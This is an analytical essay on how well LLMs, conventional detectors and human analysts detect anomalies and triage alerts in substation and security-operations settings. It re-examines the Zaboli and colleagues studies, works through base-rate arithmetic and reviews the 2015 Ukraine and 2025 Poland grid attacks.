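Zaboli and colleagues do not give the number of messages in each test, but a reader can infer it. All 24 accuracy figures in the table above are whole multiples of 1.25 percent, which is one in 80. Assuming 80 messages per test, the following counts reproduce the published rates for the runs with all eight checks:

| Run | Anomalies | Harmless | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Correct, of 80 |
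|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV, human-led, ChatGPT 4.0 | 60 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 78 |
| SV, human-led, Claude | 60 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| SV, automated, Claude | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 78 |
| GOOSE, human-led, ChatGPT 4.0 | 55 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 78 |
| GOOSE, human-led, Claude | 55 | 25 | 6 | 8 | 66 |
| GOOSE, automated, Claude | 45 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 78 |

These counts are inferred, and the true numbers could be a multiple of them, although a much larger test would be unlikely to produce only multiples of 1/80. Each "message" may also have been a short group of messages.

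If the inference is right, the best runs in the two conditions tie at 78 of 80. The 95 percent confidence interval for that score runs from about 91 to 99 percent accuracy, so the test could not have separated two good detectors anyway. On SV, the gap between the Claude runs is five messages, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. On GOOSE, the gap is 12 messages, which is too large to attribute to chance, so the automated Claude runs' better performance there needs another explanation.

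The two conditions also appear to have used different messages. Every human-led run has 60 anomalies for SV and 55 for GOOSE, whatever the model and the number of checks. The automated Claude runs have 43, 47 and 50 for SV as the checks increase, and 40, 42 and 45 for GOOSE. Giving an LLM more rules cannot change how many messages are anomalous, so either the messages or their labels must have changed between runs. The two conditions were therefore not compared on the same events. The different mix does not explain the gap, though, since reweighting the human-led Claude scores to match the automated mix gives about 93 percent on SV and 80 percent on GOOSE.

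The high share of anomalies also makes weak scores look better than they are. A program that flagged everything would have scored 75 percent on the human-led SV test, more than Claude scored with five checks.

### Where the people were

An LLM classified the messages in both conditions, and the people contributed the checks beforehand. The experiment did not measure how many anomalies a human analyst could find, so it is better described as a comparison of two ways of prompting a language model than as a contest between people and machines.

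The human-led condition trailed the automated system most in the runs without checks, by about 41 points on SV and 24 on GOOSE, with Claude in both conditions. Those runs included no human recommendations and almost no human judgment, so human judgment cannot have caused the deficit in them. As the team added written human advice, the gap narrowed to about 6 points on SV and 15 on GOOSE. If anything, these figures are evidence that human advice helps.

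A difference between models may explain part of the gap. An earlier paper from the group, *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Cybersecurity of Smart Grid Applications* (Zaboli, Choi and colleagues, 2023), reports identical human-led detection rates. It names the model as Claude 2 and lists six checks for each message type, while the 2024 study has eight. The 2024 study labels the same results "Claude Pro", a paid subscription that covers whichever models Anthropic offers at the time. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first Claude model that could read images, so the image-based automated runs probably used a newer model than the human-led runs. The automated runs may also have had two more checks.

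The experiment also didn't test the most obvious alternative, ordinary code. In 2023 the team treated a message as an attack or error if it broke at least one recommendation. Under that definition, a short program that applied a corrected list of checks would necessarily score 100 percent, without an LLM's delay. The test therefore measured how faithfully an LLM follows written rules, and two mistakes in 80 is a poor result by that standard. The automated system contains a database query that filters messages by the checks, so ordinary software may have done much of the checking.

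Zaboli and colleagues conceded in 2023 that rule-based systems often do better in specific scenarios and that the LLMs were too slow for real-time detection. They argued for LLMs on the grounds that these could also notice attacks nobody had written a rule for. That is a reasonable hope, but the test set consisted of rule violations, so it cannot confirm that LLMs would notice other attacks.

### The follow-ups

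Zaboli, Choi and Hong presented *Leveraging Conversational Generative AI for Anomaly Detection in Digital Substations* at a power engineering conference in Austin, Texas, in July 2025. Its results table repeats the Claude figures from 2024 but omits the ChatGPT 4.0 runs that had tied. Without those runs, the paper describes the automated system's superiority as "unquestionable".

That table gives no plain accuracy figures, only summary scores, and one of these contains errors that mostly favor the automated system. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The table also gives two related scores, informedness (the share of anomalies caught, plus the share of harmless messages passed, minus 1) and markedness (the share of alerts that are real, plus the share of passed messages that are harmless, minus 1). When both are positive, the three are tied together:

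MCC = √(informedness × markedness)

For human-led Claude on GOOSE with all checks, this gives √(0.571 × 0.599), or about 0.58, but the published value is 0.41. The 2024 study has the same problem. Of its 18 human-led MCC values, 15 are too low, one is too high and two are right, while those for automated Claude are accurate to within about 0.01. The corrected value for ChatGPT 4.0 on GOOSE is 0.94 instead of 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the automated system.

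*An Advanced Generative AI-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC61850-Based Communication Messages* (Zaboli, Kim and Hong, 2025), a journal version, claims an accuracy gain of up to 17.5 percent over the human-led process. That figure matches the gap in the 2024 results between automated Claude and human-led Bard on SV, the weakest human-led run with all checks, but there is no gain over the strongest human-led run.

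In August 2025 the group replaced the human-led condition with conventional detectors. Zaboli and Hong (2025), in *Generative AI for Critical Infrastructure in Smart Grids*, generated 5,000 synthetic GOOSE datasets by altering recorded messages to break chosen rules. They also rewrote the checks. In 2024, check 8 required the state number to stay the same and the sequence number to rise when the data changed, but the 2025 checks classify that pattern as a data injection attack. The LLM system reached 97.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.4 to 88.5 percent for two neural networks and a support vector machine, an older type of trained classifier.

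The comparison again lacks a program that runs the checks, and the LLM's advantage is less clear than its accuracy suggests. The LLM missed 2.1 percent of anomalies and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of normal data. The support vector machine missed 20.9 percent of anomalies but raised no false alarms, which could make it more useful where attacks are rare. The makeup of the test data is also unclear, because Zaboli and Hong report that 7 percent of it was normal, but the error rates of all four detectors fit a test set that was about 40 percent normal.

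No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, or with working analysts. Newer models have been tested on related tasks. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer built CritBench, a set of 81 tasks in digital substation environments, and tried it on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. They were studying what LLM agents could do there, including for an attacker, rather than how well the models judge alarms. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on alert triage, but its alerts do not come from substation messages. Today's models would very likely follow eight written rules better than Claude 2 did, but it is still unclear how they would compare with a person.

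### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give every participant the same fixed set of events. The background should be traffic from a working substation, which researchers can get; *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* describes detectors trained only on real operational GOOSE messages. The organizers would insert attacks into this traffic, along with harmless oddities such as relay tests and badly set timers. Their record of what they inserted should supply the correct answers, because answers based on the checks would favor whoever applies the checks most literally. Some attacks should therefore obey every check, like the forged message with correct counters that Herath and colleagues' rule-based detector could not catch.

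The same events should go to experienced utility analysts, an LLM with the checks, a plain program with the same checks, and a conventional trained detector. Another group of analysts should work with a detector's output, since that is how most utilities would use one. The analysts should get alerts instead of raw messages, along with the maintenance calendar, the relay logs and the option of phoning the site. The LLM should get the same information in writing, because otherwise the test would mostly measure who had the better evidence.

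The comparison also needs a large sample. Telling a true accuracy of 97.5 percent from one of 95 percent takes about 900 separate events per condition, or fewer if every condition uses the same events. Measuring the false alarm rate takes more. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless events, the result would establish only, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is below one in 1,000. At a minute each, those events would take one analyst 50 hours, so the organizers would have to share them among many people, with enough overlap to measure how often two analysts disagree. Studies on that scale are possible. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on general security teams, includes a field study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months.

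Moore chose alarm thresholds on data kept separate from the final test so that the test could not influence them, and anyone who adjusts an LLM's prompt should do the same. The organizers should name the exact model version, run it several times and count a crash or a refusal as a failure. They should also publish the messages, prompts and individual verdicts. Alberto (2026) has already released a dataset and code for a system that detects forged GOOSE messages and responds to them. If the individual verdicts from 2024 were available, readers would not have to infer the number of messages from the percentages.

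## False alarms and missed attacks when attacks are rare

With all eight checks, Zaboli and colleagues' automated system flagged 97.78 percent of the GOOSE anomalies and 2.86 percent of the harmless messages. Nearly every alert was correct because more than half of the test messages were anomalies. Attacks are so rare on a working substation network that nearly all alerts from a detector with these error rates would be false alarms.

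### From error rates to the value of an alert

Suppose a detector examines N events, and a share b of them are attacks. It flags a share d of the attacks (the detection rate) and a share f of the harmless events (the false alarm rate). That makes dbN true alerts and f(1 − b)N false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule, and the result does not depend on N. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the rule to a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of which belong to two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness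 far more than the detection rate does.

Now take the GOOSE detector and assume that one message in a million belongs to an attack:

precision = (0.9778 × 0.000001) / (0.9778 × 0.000001 + 0.0286 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000034

About one alert in 29,000 would be true. A network that carries 50 messages a second carries 4.32 million a day. About four of those would be attack messages, and the detector would probably flag all four, along with more than 120,000 harmless ones.

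| Share of messages that are attacks | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 45 in 80 (the test) | 98 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 26 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.34 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0034 percent |

An attack rate of one in a million favors the detector, since it assumes an attack every day and most substations presumably see none on most days. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it seems to rest on a single message. For one false alarm in 35, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 15 percent. Even at 0.07 percent, only about one alert in 740 would be true.

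The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

true alerts / false alerts = (b / (1 − b)) × (d / f)

Here d/f is about 34, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 34. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from one in a million to 34 in a million. Perfect detection would raise the multiplier from 34 to 35, while halving the false alarms would double it. A second check that is equally good, and fails for unrelated reasons, multiplies the odds by 34 again. An alert would have to pass four such checks, including the first, before it was more likely to be real than not, and more than four if the checks tend to fail together.

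### Counting incidents instead of messages

Analysts would not open 120,000 alerts one by one, since security software usually groups related alerts into incidents. Grouping improves precision only if it reduces the number of harmless items by a larger factor than the number of attacks. Axelsson bundled every ten records into one event, for both intrusions and ordinary activity, which cut the number of decisions tenfold but left the base rate at two in 100,000.

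Suppose the 50 messages a second come from 50 devices that each send one, and software bundles each device's messages by the minute. That makes 72,000 bundles a day, and the day's four attack messages might all fall into one of them. A detector that judged whole bundles with the same error rates as before would raise about 2,060 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in 2,100 would be real. A detector that judged each message separately and flagged any bundle with a suspicious message in it would raise far more false alerts. If errors were scattered at random, it would flag a harmless bundle of 60 messages with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0286)^60, or about 82 percent.

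But errors on control networks are probably not random. Each of these devices sends about 80,000 messages a day, so two badly configured ones could cause nearly all of the 120,000 false alerts, much like the four RTUs that Mai and colleagues found breaking their protocol's standard in every packet. An engineer who grouped the alerts by device would then have only two cases to investigate, and might fix both permanently. A utility therefore can't predict from the false alarm rate alone how much work a detector will create.

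The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector receives data. Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, tested nine algorithms on simulated hourly output from power plants in Switzerland, Spain and Germany. With hourly readings, a detector makes 24 decisions a day per plant, so even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce only about one false alarm every four days. Few of the alarms would be real, but someone could check them all. The test is weak evidence about rare attacks, because Gillioz and colleagues put false data into 10 percent of the labeled time steps. They also chose a score in which one missed attack counts as much as four false alarms.

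Grouping alerts also helps reduce missed attacks. An analyst who receives 1,000 alerts about one break-in needs to take only one of them seriously to catch it. But each group gets a single verdict, so one wrong decision can dismiss the whole attack.

### What the alerts in a working center consist of

Most measurements of real alerts come from security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's networks around the clock. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 percent of them were related to successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks. Another 49 percent were benign triggers, meaning that a detection rule worked correctly but the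 activity had a legitimate explanation.

The base rate is much higher in triage (one in 10,000) than in flagging (one in a million), because the detector has already discarded most of the harmless traffic. A study of one task therefore can't simply use the other's base rate. There were also far fewer incidents than alerts. The SOC recorded 11 successful attacks in those years. In one of them, an intruder got in through a badly configured database and set off about 1,100 alerts by using the machine to scan other systems and guess passwords.

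Four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, even by a better analyst or triage program. Unlike a utility, the supercomputing center opens parts of its network to researchers around the world, which affects the alerts it gets.

The often-quoted figure of 99 percent for false alarms is one lead analyst's estimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*, and the analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most of these alarms were benign triggers and that the figure doesn't necessarily measure how well the technology works. For example, another interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Later papers have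 nevertheless cited the 99 percent as an empirical finding.

A benign trigger is hard to remove by improving the detector, because the detector lacks the information that explains the event. A person or program that has that information can decide whether to close the alert.

### How often analysts are wrong

Few studies count analysts' errors against known answers. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) did so for 12 full-time analysts at a security operations center (SOC) in the German-speaking region. The SOC monitors industrial controllers as well as office computers. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from its records and could use their normal tools, which did not include AI.

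The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83 percent, but that figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. On the two cases that were real attacks, they made 19 correct calls out of 24, left one answer blank and dismissed the attack four times, a miss rate of about 17 percent. On the four harmless cases, they left two of 48 answers blank and raised five false alarms, a false alarm rate of about 10 percent. With only 24 decisions on real attacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent. Security software had already blocked the threat in both attack cases, which may have led some analysts to consider the case closed.

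Even the answers treated as correct are debatable. Moosmann and colleagues list a flood of routine Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but call it a true alarm in a footnote because the machine should never have sent that traffic.

The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In a case about software developers' traffic, 11 of the 12 analysts recognized a false alarm, but only one could say what had caused it. This weakens the argument that people should decide because they can explain their decisions. It also suggests that some of the correct decisions came from a sense of what is usually harmless, which is least reliable when something rare happens.

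Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of making real attacks scarcer. Their 52 volunteers came mostly from a university, some of them from two computer security courses. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about logins from two cities too far apart for someone to have traveled between them in time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The first group caught 78 percent of the true alarms on average and the second caught 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The median share of escalated alarms that were true was 80 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second.

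The larger share of false alarms explains most of the second result, rather than poorer judgment. The published averages imply that the first group escalated about 28 percent of the harmless alarms and the second about 23 percent, so the second group was no more prone to escalate them. If the first group had faced the second group's alarms with the same error rates as before, its precision would have been about 31 percent by Bayes' rule. Analysts' precision falls when real attacks are rarer, just as a detector's does. The second group did take longer, at 21 seconds per alarm compared with 16 for the first.

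People may also get worse at noticing attacks when almost every alarm is false, though a false-alarm rate of 86 percent is too low to test this. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment on phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious messages only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless. At the supercomputing center, well over 99 percent of alerts were unrelated to a successful attack.

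None of these studies tested people on alerts from a substation or a grid control room. The closest setting was the SOC in Moosmann and colleagues' study, where the six cases concerned network scans, Wi-Fi, malware and office software. Grid analysts might do better, because the same machines exchange the same kinds of message for years and analysts can resolve many alerts by phoning the site. They might also do worse, because many will never have seen a real attack on their own network. These studies are therefore not enough to estimate a miss rate for grid analysts.

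### Five AI designs that missed at least 40 percent

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most detailed recent test of AI triage. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity on an office network. An LLM agent receives one alert at a time, searches the surrounding records and either closes the alert or sends it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were related to an attack.

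Five common ways of organizing such an agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, did badly. The miss counts below for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4 percent) |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, with each result guiding the next search | 116 (51.6 percent) |
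| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2 percent) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1 percent) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70.2 percent) |

The investigation records point to two main causes of the missed attacks. The first is that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. But a search may come back empty only because the agent looked for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Dismissing an alert after empty searches was usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed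 attacks. Those 211 were about a third of all missed attacks, so empty searches are only part of the explanation.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification's were mostly missed attacks. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new record and had only reread what it already had. Chain-of-Verification also used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt, which was the simplest of the five designs and the best.

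All 225 alerts came from one campaign, however, so missing 40 percent of them does not mean missing 40 percent of attacks. Web scanning produced 220 of the alerts, as the attacker tried lists of page addresses and probed a WordPress site for weaknesses. Even the worst design passed 67 alerts to an analyst, who would very likely have noticed the campaign. The test is less informative about quieter steps. Only two alerts concerned privilege escalation, where an intruder gains greater control of a machine, and attacks on a substation could look more like that than like a noisy scan.

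### A design with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first investigates and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third decides the outcome, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven, or 3.1 percent, of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

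The challenger and the judge probably contributed less to the drop in misses than the design suggests. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each concerned a harmless alert that the first agent had wanted to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full system each missed four. False alarms fell from five to one with the review, but that difference could be due to chance. The low miss rate seems to come mainly from how the first agent investigates. It has written instructions that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan. Those instructions suit a test made up almost entirely of scans.

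A second scenario, with a web-server break-in, password cracking and data theft, partly eases this worry, because AIDA caught all but one of the scenario's 20 or so attack alerts. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's scores, while Llama 3.1 8B, another open model of similar size, missed over 90 percent of the attacks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models may do better.

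Most of the alerts AIDA escalates would also be false alarms if attacks were rare enough. In the main test, 18 percent of alerts were attack-related, and about 95 percent of those that AIDA escalated were real. Its published scores imply 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 percent. At the supercomputing center's rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts, fewer than one in 100 of the alerts AIDA escalated would be real. Direct-Prompt raised only one false alarm in the test, so a utility with very rare attacks and few analysts would have a real choice between the two detectors, which isn't apparent from the headline miss rates.

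When attacks are rare, nearly every dismissal is correct, so AIDA's 99.3 percent rate of correct dismissals is as uninformative as the accuracy of Moore's autoencoder.

### Other measurements of AI triage

The most evidence from live work comes from a system that the security company Sophos uses for its customers. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that learns from how analysts handled similar alerts. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36 percent. The model mainly predicts whether an analyst would have opened an investigation, and an alert that analysts leave out of an investigation is immediately labelled "benign". If analysts habitually dismiss a certain attack, the model will learn to dismiss it too, and those dismissals may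 well be recorded as correct in the statistics.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also found that several cooperating agents did better than one, with a false positive rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for a single agent with the same tools. It is unclear what this rate measures, because the paper's definition refers to alerts that the system judged not to need action. Read literally, this definition would make the rate a measure of wrong dismissals. The results table gives no separate miss rate.

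*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviews 87 core studies and finds that only a small subset tested their methods in production or the field. AIDA's low miss rate comes from a replay and the analysts' 17 percent from six selected cases on another network, so the two figures can't show that AI makes fewer mistakes than people.

### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

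A second opinion helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. The errors of the 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study came fairly close to this. Two analysts made five of the nine wrong calls, and at least nine analysts judged each of the six cases correctly, so a majority vote would have been right on all six. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a second analyst would often catch the first one's mistake.

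The errors of the five AI designs were more alike, which is unsurprising because the designs shared a model. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five caught 32. If their misses had been independent, those numbers would have been about nine and four. The designs still differed enough to be useful together. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would have caught 88 percent of the attack alerts, but it would also have flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones, which is far too many when attacks are rare.

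None of these studies measured how often people and machines made the same errors on the same alerts, but there are reasons to expect some overlap. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations, with planted attacks among the alerts. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence, much as the LLM agents did after an empty search. A model trained on analysts' decisions, like Sophos's, inherits some of their blind spots. Some errors also come from the evidence itself. Three of AIDA's seven misses were alerts whose log entry was identical, apart from the time and a process number, to one from harmless activity, so an analyst who read only that entry could not have told them apart either.

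Other errors appear to differ between analysts and software. Analysts ran out of time, skipped details and left answers blank, and their errors varied from person to person. Software does not tire, but it can repeat one mistake on every similar alert, so an attacker who finds the mistake can keep exploiting it. This difference is the best argument for using both, although the argument is weaker if analysts see the software's result first and go along with it.

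How a utility combines the program and its analysts matters as much as how well each performs. As an illustration, take AIDA's miss rate of 3.1 percent and the analysts' 17 percent, and suppose their errors are independent. If the program closes the alerts it considers harmless and an analyst judges the rest, an attack is caught only when both recognize it, and together they miss about 20 percent. If both examine every alert and either can escalate it, they miss about 0.5 percent, but their false alarms add up and the analyst saves no time. Only the first arrangement reduces the workload, and it can never miss fewer attacks than the analyst would alone if each alert got the same care and time.

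Having an analyst review the GOOSE detector's alerts would not make them reliable either. At the error rates in Moosmann and colleagues' study, an analyst's decision to escalate an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by roughly eight. Combined with the detector's factor of 34, that raises odds of one in a million to about one in 4,000. Raising them further requires evidence from outside the message stream, such as an independent sensor or a call to the site. A utility would gain more from connecting such evidence to its alerts than from having a second person or machine read the same packets.

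## Response time and the cost of a wrong automatic action

Some decisions on a substation network must be made within milliseconds, while a call to the site takes minutes. Others can wait for days, because attackers often spend weeks or months inside a network before they damage anything. Whether a detector should act alone therefore depends on how long the decision can wait and how much harm a mistaken action would do.

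### From microseconds to months

In Herath and colleagues' laboratory substation, current samples arrive about 208 microseconds apart, and the standard requires a GOOSE trip message to arrive within about 4 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light, so nobody can approve a trip message before it is due. LLMs probably can't either, since Zaboli and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that theirs were too slow for real-time detection. Only relays and short programs with fixed rules are fast enough, so the need for speed is a good reason to automate but a weak reason to use more elaborate kinds of AI.

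Intrusions move far more slowly than messages. The fastest figure comes from a test by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells security services. AI agents attacking an isolated OT laboratory went from the network's perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Real intrusions have taken much longer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, traces suspicious activity at a large heat and power plant back to the spring before the attack. The team's August 2026 *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a smaller plant where the intruder needed 11 days.

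| What happens | Time | Can a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Next current sample arrives | 208 microseconds | No |
| GOOSE trip message has to arrive | About 4 milliseconds | No |
| Volunteer judges a login alarm (Layman and Roden) | 16 to 21 seconds | Yes, with little evidence |
| Analyst judges a recorded case (Moosmann and colleagues) | About 5 minutes | Yes |
| AI agents reach a laboratory control network | Just over 16 minutes | Yes, if someone is on duty |
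| Staff at the smaller Polish plant start repairs after the attack | About 30 minutes | Yes |
| Intruder prepares at the smaller Polish plant | 11 days | Yes |
| Suspicious activity precedes the attack at the larger plant | 7 to 9 months | Yes |

People are too slow to judge individual trip messages or to save the first computers once destructive software is running. By the Polish figures, they have days or longer to deal with earlier steps, such as a stolen password or a network scan. The laboratory figure suggests that this margin may shrink, although it excludes the time an attacker needs to get through the perimeter.

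### How quickly industrial companies notice

The best-known figures on detection times come from a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 professionals in many sectors, only 20 percent of whom worked in energy. About 22 percent of respondents, or some 71 organizations, had had an incident in the past year. They detected 49 percent of the incidents within 24 hours of the break-in and 17 percent after more than a month; 13 percent of the answers were "unknown".

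Summaries of the survey give different figures for containment, the point at which an attacker can do no further damage. The report's key findings and SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) report that organizations contained 60 percent of incidents within 48 hours. Christopher (2025), who wrote the report, gives 55 percent in a summary, *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*.

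The full results don't clearly support either 55 or 60 percent as the share of incidents contained within 48 hours. Organizations contained 65 percent of incidents within 24 hours of detecting them, so the share within 48 hours of detection must be at least that high. If the 48 hours start at the break-in, the share can't exceed the share of incidents detected by then, which is at most 63 percent. To reach 60 percent, organizations would have to have contained almost all of those incidents within the same two days. The 65 percent figure for containment within 24 hours of detection is safer to use. With so few incidents, the gap between 55 and 60 percent is only about four organizations.

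SANS repeated the survey in 2026 with 696 practitioners. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the share reporting an incident rose from 22 to 34 percent. Organizations caught 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes this as a fall from more than half in 2025, but the 2025 report gives 49 percent. A drop from 49 to 41 percent could easily be chance, because the earlier survey recorded few incidents. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38 percent of the 2026 incidents, more than any other method.

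Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, gives a much worse figure than SANS. According to the company's statement in CIO Influence, industrial organizations take an average of 42 days to detect and contain ransomware in OT, or 5 days if they can see their whole network. Both the Dragos and SANS figures can be right, because a few incidents that last months can pull the average far above the typical case. Organizations that pay for full monitoring probably also have more staff and better plans, which may explain part of the shorter time.

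These figures don't separate decisions by people from decisions by software. But only 12 percent of the 2025 respondents had recently installed or expanded tools that automate the response to OT incidents, the lowest share for any technology on SANS's list. So people probably made most of the containment decisions, usually within a day of detection. That is fast enough to interrupt an intruder who is still exploring but far too slow to stop one who has started opening breakers.

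### Ukraine, December 23, 2015

In 2016, SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center published the standard analysis of this attack. The intruders emailed infected Office documents to staff at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, stole passwords and spent at least six months in the networks, learning how the control rooms worked. The companies apparently did not monitor their control networks continuously, and nobody stopped the intrusion.

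On the afternoon of December 23, operators at one company watched a cursor move across a screen by itself and open breakers. They tried to take back control, but the intruders logged them out and changed the password. Within about half an hour, the intruders struck three companies and cut power to some 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the software in devices that linked substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

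People noticed this attack only when they could do little about it. Faster analysts would have made little difference in the last half hour, but they would have had the previous six months to detect it.

An automatic rule might have limited the damage at the end, for example by cutting the remote connection after the third unexplained breaker operation. The rule would have had to be based on the pattern of commands, since each command was valid and came through the operators' own software. But operators sometimes open many breakers within minutes for good reasons, such as a storm or a power shortage, and the rule would then take away their control when they urgently needed it.

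### Poland, December 29, 2025

Ten years later, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, and a smaller one that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. We can use CERT Polska's two reports to identify who or what noticed each step.

| When | Where | What the attacker did | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
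| March to May 2025 | Larger plant | Reached the server that manages user accounts | Logs recorded it, and investigators pieced it together later |
| About a month later | Larger plant | Tried to steal passwords from a computer's memory | Security software flagged it |
| Late July | Larger plant | Copied the whole account database | No reaction on record |
| December 18 to 25 | Smaller plant | Scanned the network, guessed passwords, connected to three controllers | Traffic logs recorded much of it |
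| December 29, about 7:00 | Smaller plant | Stopped the controllers of a turbine and a water system | Staff noticed and blamed a contractor |
| December 29, morning | Larger plant | Launched software that destroys files | Antivirus missed it, but other security software stopped it |
| December 29 | Wind and solar farms | Disabled the RTUs and other devices | Grid operators lost contact with the farms |

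At the larger plant, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches what programs do on each computer, stopped the destruction. It detected the malware using canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when something starts to change them. By then the malware was already running on more than 100 machines, and the software halted it on all of them. The attacker tried a modified version the same day, which the software also blocked.

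This is the strongest case for automatic action in the Polish attacks, but the circumstances explain much of its success. Legitimate programs have almost no reason to alter a decoy file, so the alert was very likely to be real. If it was false, halting one program on an office-type computer would do little harm. An odd GOOSE message is less certain to be an attack, and a wrong automatic response to it could do more harm. The protection also did not stop the attacker from starting a server from a separate Linux system and overwriting parts of its disks, probably because security software installed in Windows could not reach that activity.

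The same EDR software had flagged the likely password theft about six months earlier. CERT Polska describes no response to that alert, and the attacker later copied the account database. The intruder also made detection harder by logging in the way employees did and, in the spring, mostly during business hours. The investigators could not fully confirm that the spring and December intruders were the same. The plant's software was fast enough in December, but human or automated triage had failed long before, when a person would have had months to follow up the alert.

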